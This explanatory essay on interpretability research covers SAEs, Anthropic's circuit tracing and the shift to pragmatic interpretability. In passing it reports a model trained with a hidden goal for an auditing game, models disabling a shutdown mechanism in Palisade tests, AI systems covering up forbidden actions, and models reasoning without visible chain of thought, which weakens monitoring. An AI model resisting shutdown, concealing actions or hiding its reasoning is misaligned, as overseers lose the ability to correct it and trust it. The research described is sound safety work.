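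Nanda now thinks SAEs are best when researchers don't know what they are looking for, and that researchers who do know and can collect examples should train a probe. His favourite evidence for SAEs is an auditing study led by Marks, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. Only some of the teams could use SAEs. Most teams found the goal, and one team with an SAE won so easily that its New York member finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work.

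Nanda describes this as the kind of thing he wants interpretability to do for safety. But there were so few teams that the result could have depended a lot on who was on them. Marks also acknowledged in the exchange on X that semantic search, which looks through the training data for passages with a given meaning, was a good baseline in the same game.

Nanda also cites work in which SAEs used newspaper headlines and click data to generate explanations of what attracts readers. These explanations were better than those from established methods, and faster and cheaper to produce. In a simpler auditing project he supervised, researchers trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. SAEs recovered the word a decent fraction of the time, but so did methods that used only the model's outputs.

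Marks thinks there is a third kind of case, in which researchers know the concept but can't collect data that isolates it. In one he had worked on earlier, a classifier guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. His team identified the gender-related SAE features by reading their descriptions and switched them off, without needing data that separated gender from profession. In the annotated list, Nanda had called this work particularly exciting as a possible first real-world application of SAEs. By 2025 Marks conceded that simply deleting gendered words did well on the same task. He still believed the approach would matter on harder problems, such as distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what it expects people to believe.

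## Circuit tracing (2025): useful, costly and partial

An SAE can show which concepts are present while a model works, but not how one leads to another. Anthropic published two papers on this problem on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

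In 2024, Nanda published *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* with Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski. Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic of their graphs is essentially the same as that paper's, so if circuit tracing did well, that would reflect well on Nanda's earlier work.

### How the method works

The main obstacle to tracing circuits is the MLP layer. A feature before the layer affects later features through thousands of neurons, and the effect depends on what else is in the activation. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs the activation it receives, a transcoder imitates the layer by predicting the layer's output from the layer's input, using only a few active features. Researchers can then follow influence through those features instead of the neurons.

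In the 2024 paper, each transcoder's features contributed to the output of a single layer. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. Let x_l be the residual stream at layer l, a_l the strengths of that layer's features, and y'_l the predicted output of the MLP there:

```
a_l  = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)
y'_l = W_dec,1→l a_1 + W_dec,2→l a_2 + ... + W_dec,l→l a_l
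```

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A per-layer transcoder has only the last term of the sum. If the model writes the same concept over six layers, per-layer transcoders may need six features for it, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one. This makes the graphs much simpler.

The imitation is far from exact. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer test model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the prompts, excluding easy ones where the model was more than 80% sure of the right answer. So for each prompt they study, they build a corrected copy of the model. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token takes from each other token)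 and the scaling factors that normalise the model's activations at the values they had on that prompt.

With all this fixed, the influence of one feature on another is just the first feature's strength times a constant weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of the influences on it. Here is an example with invented numbers for a feature that makes the model say "Austin":

| Source | Strength | Weight | Contribution |
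|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error nodes | | | 0.3 |
| Total input | | | 4.0 |

Texas accounts for half of the input, and 0.3 of it is unexplained. The full graph has a sum like this for every active feature on every token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph, typically removing 90% of the nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and the researchers group and label the important ones by hand.

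Because the method freezes attention, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mostly affects where the model attends, which their method leaves out.

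The researchers built the corrected copy so that it gives exactly the same output as the real model on its one prompt, but it may compute that output differently. To check, they change features in the real model and see whether the effects match the graph. Some of these checks are trivial because the procedure holds the earlier layers at chosen values, so the features there must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

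### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first infer that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

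When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed "say a capital", it answered with something that wasn't a capital. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, identified the California features, and substituted them for the Texas features while Haiku processed the original prompt. Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step is real, because the swap should not have changed the answer if the model relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

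The result also holds in a much weaker model, Google's open Gemma 2 2B. In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (August 2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations reported finding the same path through Texas, along with shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, describes a test on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can make these graphs. Suppressing the Texas step made the model answer Albany, the capital of New York, and suppressing the capital step made it answer Texas. Lin considers this strong evidence for the circuit but not proof.

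The shortcut affects how much a tidy diagram can explain. Nanda made a similar point to 80,000 Hours, using the question of which sport Michael Jordan plays. A model probably looks up the fact, but it may also favour "basketball" because the question contains the word "Jordan", or because basketball is a common sport. He thinks anyone who claims to have fully understood an answer has to account for all the countless small influences like these.

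Circuit tracing can also reveal things its users didn't expect. Haiku wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise the second line and find a rhyme when it reached the end, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the probability of the final word, while doing the same at other tokens had no effect. Nanda recommends SAEs for the same kind of open-ended search.

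But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, they couldn't tell whether the model had failed to plan or the transcoder had missed the planning. They estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. This is a rough estimate of how often they felt they had learned something, which is a weaker standard than having an explanation that passed every test. The published cases are selected successes, and the researchers say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

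### Nanda's assessments in 2025

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues, including Nanda, doubted that transcoders would be "a gamechanger any time soon". They were judging a whole family of methods, mainly on the evidence about SAEs, and were not reviewing Anthropic's two papers.

Nanda commented on those papers on 17 July, the first of his two days of recording with Wiblin. He was describing tools he would want for working out why a model had done something suspicious, from reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) to techniques "even fancier than SAEs", such as transcoders. He said Anthropic had "some lovely papers" on transcoders. He said the technique helps researchers understand how a model's thoughts are formed, but called it "ludicrously expensive, even by the standards of SAEs". He expected something in this range of tools to work, but didn't say it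 would be transcoders.

Cross-layer transcoders need a lot of computing resources, largely because each feature has a separate set of decoder weights for every layer it writes to. The transcoder for the 18-layer model covers 17 MLP layers, so features in the first need 17 sets, features in the second need 16, and so on, for a total of 153. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features would need 17. Activations also take up a lot of storage. According to Lindsey and colleagues' joint report, saving them from all layers of a model with only a billion parameters takes over 130 terabytes for a billion tokens.

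But researchers bear most of this expense only once. Ameisen and colleagues argue that the better graphs justify it, and Nanda mentioned that a team can train an SAE or transcoder once and then reuse it many times with little compute. By August, the collaborators had released cross-layer transcoders for two small open models, and Neuronpedia's users had made over 7,000 graphs. Reuse helps less with a new frontier model, which would need a new transcoder.

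Versions that need less compute may also be good enough for some purposes. In the joint report's tests on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally beat per-layer ones even with the same number of parameters, but the per-layer ones were "not dramatically worse". Giving per-layer transcoders an extra linear connection, to get the same benefit with less compute, didn't clearly help on GPT-2. Ameisen and colleagues say even raw neurons can produce useful graphs.

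Nanda signed two parts of the joint report. He wrote the overview of interpretability methods with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and Tom McGrath, chief scientist of Goodfire. They compare the field to biology, where scientists need different tools for molecules, organs and ecosystems. They write that much of what researchers know about language models comes from watching their behaviour, but that some questions, such as whether a model really plans, require looking inside. Attribution graphs supply hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening on the model or by other means. They conclude that "existing microscopes, while imperfect, are sufficient to answer many important questions", and they want the field to spend more of its effort using them.

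This is more positive than the March post, but the two are compatible, because a tool can answer important questions without transforming the field. The overview also covers far more than transcoders, and three people had to agree on the wording, so it isn't clear that Nanda had become more enthusiastic about circuit tracing in particular.

The other part is a list of future directions by Nanda and Lindsey. Several of their questions are in effect requests for baselines. They ask whether a language model could guess the causal steps behind a behaviour without a graph, and whether researchers could automate the testing of many linear probes. They accept that graphs can produce much more detailed hypotheses than prompting can, but ask which practical uses need that much detail. They also suggest comparing tools by how long researchers take to get from a strange new behaviour to a correct explanation.

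These questions bear on a disagreement about how to judge the method. In the March biology paper, Lindsey and colleagues argued that qualitative investigations are ultimately the best test, just as a microscope's value lies in the discoveries made with it. Nanda prefers downstream tasks. The August list partly combines the two approaches, since it includes a request for objectively checkable tasks that are directly about understanding and a warning that benchmarks can mislead. A timed contest of this kind would be a fairer test of circuit tracing than the harmful-request test was of SAEs, because the graphs are meant to find unknown mechanisms.

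### What the graphs miss

Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen signed the joint report's section on limitations, so it isn't Nanda's own account. Their first point is that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Kantamneni and colleagues had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. This might work because last digits can be added by turning a dial marked 0 to 9. For 57 + 39, turning nine places from 7 gives 6, the last digit of 96. The same rule gives the last digit of the sum for any pair of whole numbers.

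Attribution graphs for addition don't recover this structure. They contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 7 plus a number ending in 9. The table can give the right answers, so checking the outputs might not reveal the problem. Training rewards a transcoder for predicting the layer's output with few active features, but doesn't require it to preserve the dial.

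This limitation affects the kind of structure that first made Nanda ambitious. In earlier work, he examined the weights of a small model trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and found that it used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. He told 80,000 Hours that he'd had no idea they would be there.

The second limitation is that each graph covers only one prompt. It can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes x + y in general. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen suggest merging graphs from many prompts or training new kinds of replacement model.

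The third is that error nodes are often too common. An error node has no incoming connections, so when much of an answer's support comes from one, the researcher can't trace that support any further back. The graph at least shows how much is missing, unlike a summary diagram.

### From full understanding to a "medium big deal"

Nanda's views on circuit tracing reflect a broader shift in his thinking, which he summarises as moving from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". When he entered the field, he thought researchers might come to understand everything important inside a model, and that this was worth attempting even though it would likely fail. In July 2025 he still thought it had been worth trying, but said the ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well". He had previously seen a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw "a high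 chance this is a medium big deal".

His main reason is that too much of the model remains unexplained. Even if researchers explain most of it, deception could still be hiding in the rest. About two months before the interview, he published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* in a personal capacity. He doesn't think any other method can give a guarantee either, but he considers a fairly reliable detector very valuable as one safeguard among several.

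Nanda now divides the field into three kinds of work. Ambitious reverse-engineering has high risk and high reward, while applied interpretability, such as monitoring a model with probes, has low risk and low reward. "Model biology" falls between them. It studies high-level properties, such as a model's goals, and its findings should hold even if the tools are somewhat imprecise. Anthropic also calls its circuit work biology, but Nanda's version doesn't have to involve a model's internals.

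His favourite example is a study by his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had shown that models about to be shut down partway through a set of maths problems sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism. Rajamanoharan read the chain of thought and found that the model seemed confused about which instruction mattered more. When he told it that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, it stopped resisting. The team had expected to need more advanced methods, but ended the investigation there.

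Nanda also set out the case against his position. Some researchers are more optimistic that the unexplained remainder will become small enough not to matter, which he regards as a judgement call. Others agree with him that it won't, but think that aiming for full understanding is still the best way to discover useful tools, since that is how the field developed SAEs. He called this second view "a fairly reasonable perspective", though he doesn't hold it. Circuit tracing gives that view some support, because the finding about planned rhymes came from a programme that aimed to reverse-engineer models. Nanda wants some people to continue ambitious work and objects only to how large a share of the field was doing it.

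In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and their colleagues made the pragmatic approach their team's policy. They want to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose ones that suit their skills, and measure progress on tasks with clear results. They also recommend "method minimalism", or starting with prompting, steering, probes or reading the chain of thought and designing a new method only after these fail. They leave room for curiosity-driven work if researchers limit their time on it and eventually validate their findings on a task. Under this policy a team could still use attribution graphs, but it would rarely start with them.

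Nanda presented the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He first mentioned a case study that had influenced him, "great work from Anthropic Interpretability" on Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluation awareness, or recognition that it is being tested. In July he had suggested that interpretability could detect such thoughts or even disable them.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

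A year later Anthropic's team announced a similar shift. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey says the team increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and deployment, and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

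The two teams now agree on a lot, but they give different reasons. Nanda's team was reacting largely to SAEs performing worse than simpler methods. Lindsey emphasises new safety needs. Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking".

Nanda and Lindsey also differ in how much they rely on the chain of thought. Nanda's method minimalism makes reading it one of the first things to try, although in July 2025 he guessed that it would stay valuable for only another one to three years. By December 2026 Lindsey had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. If the trend continues, reading the chain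 of thought, the simplest method on Nanda's list, will fail more often, and by his rule his team should then turn to more complex methods.

The order of events doesn't show that Nanda persuaded Anthropic. Lindsey and Nanda both signed the call for more practical work in August 2025, sixteen months before the announcement, and Nanda says Anthropic's research shaped his thinking.
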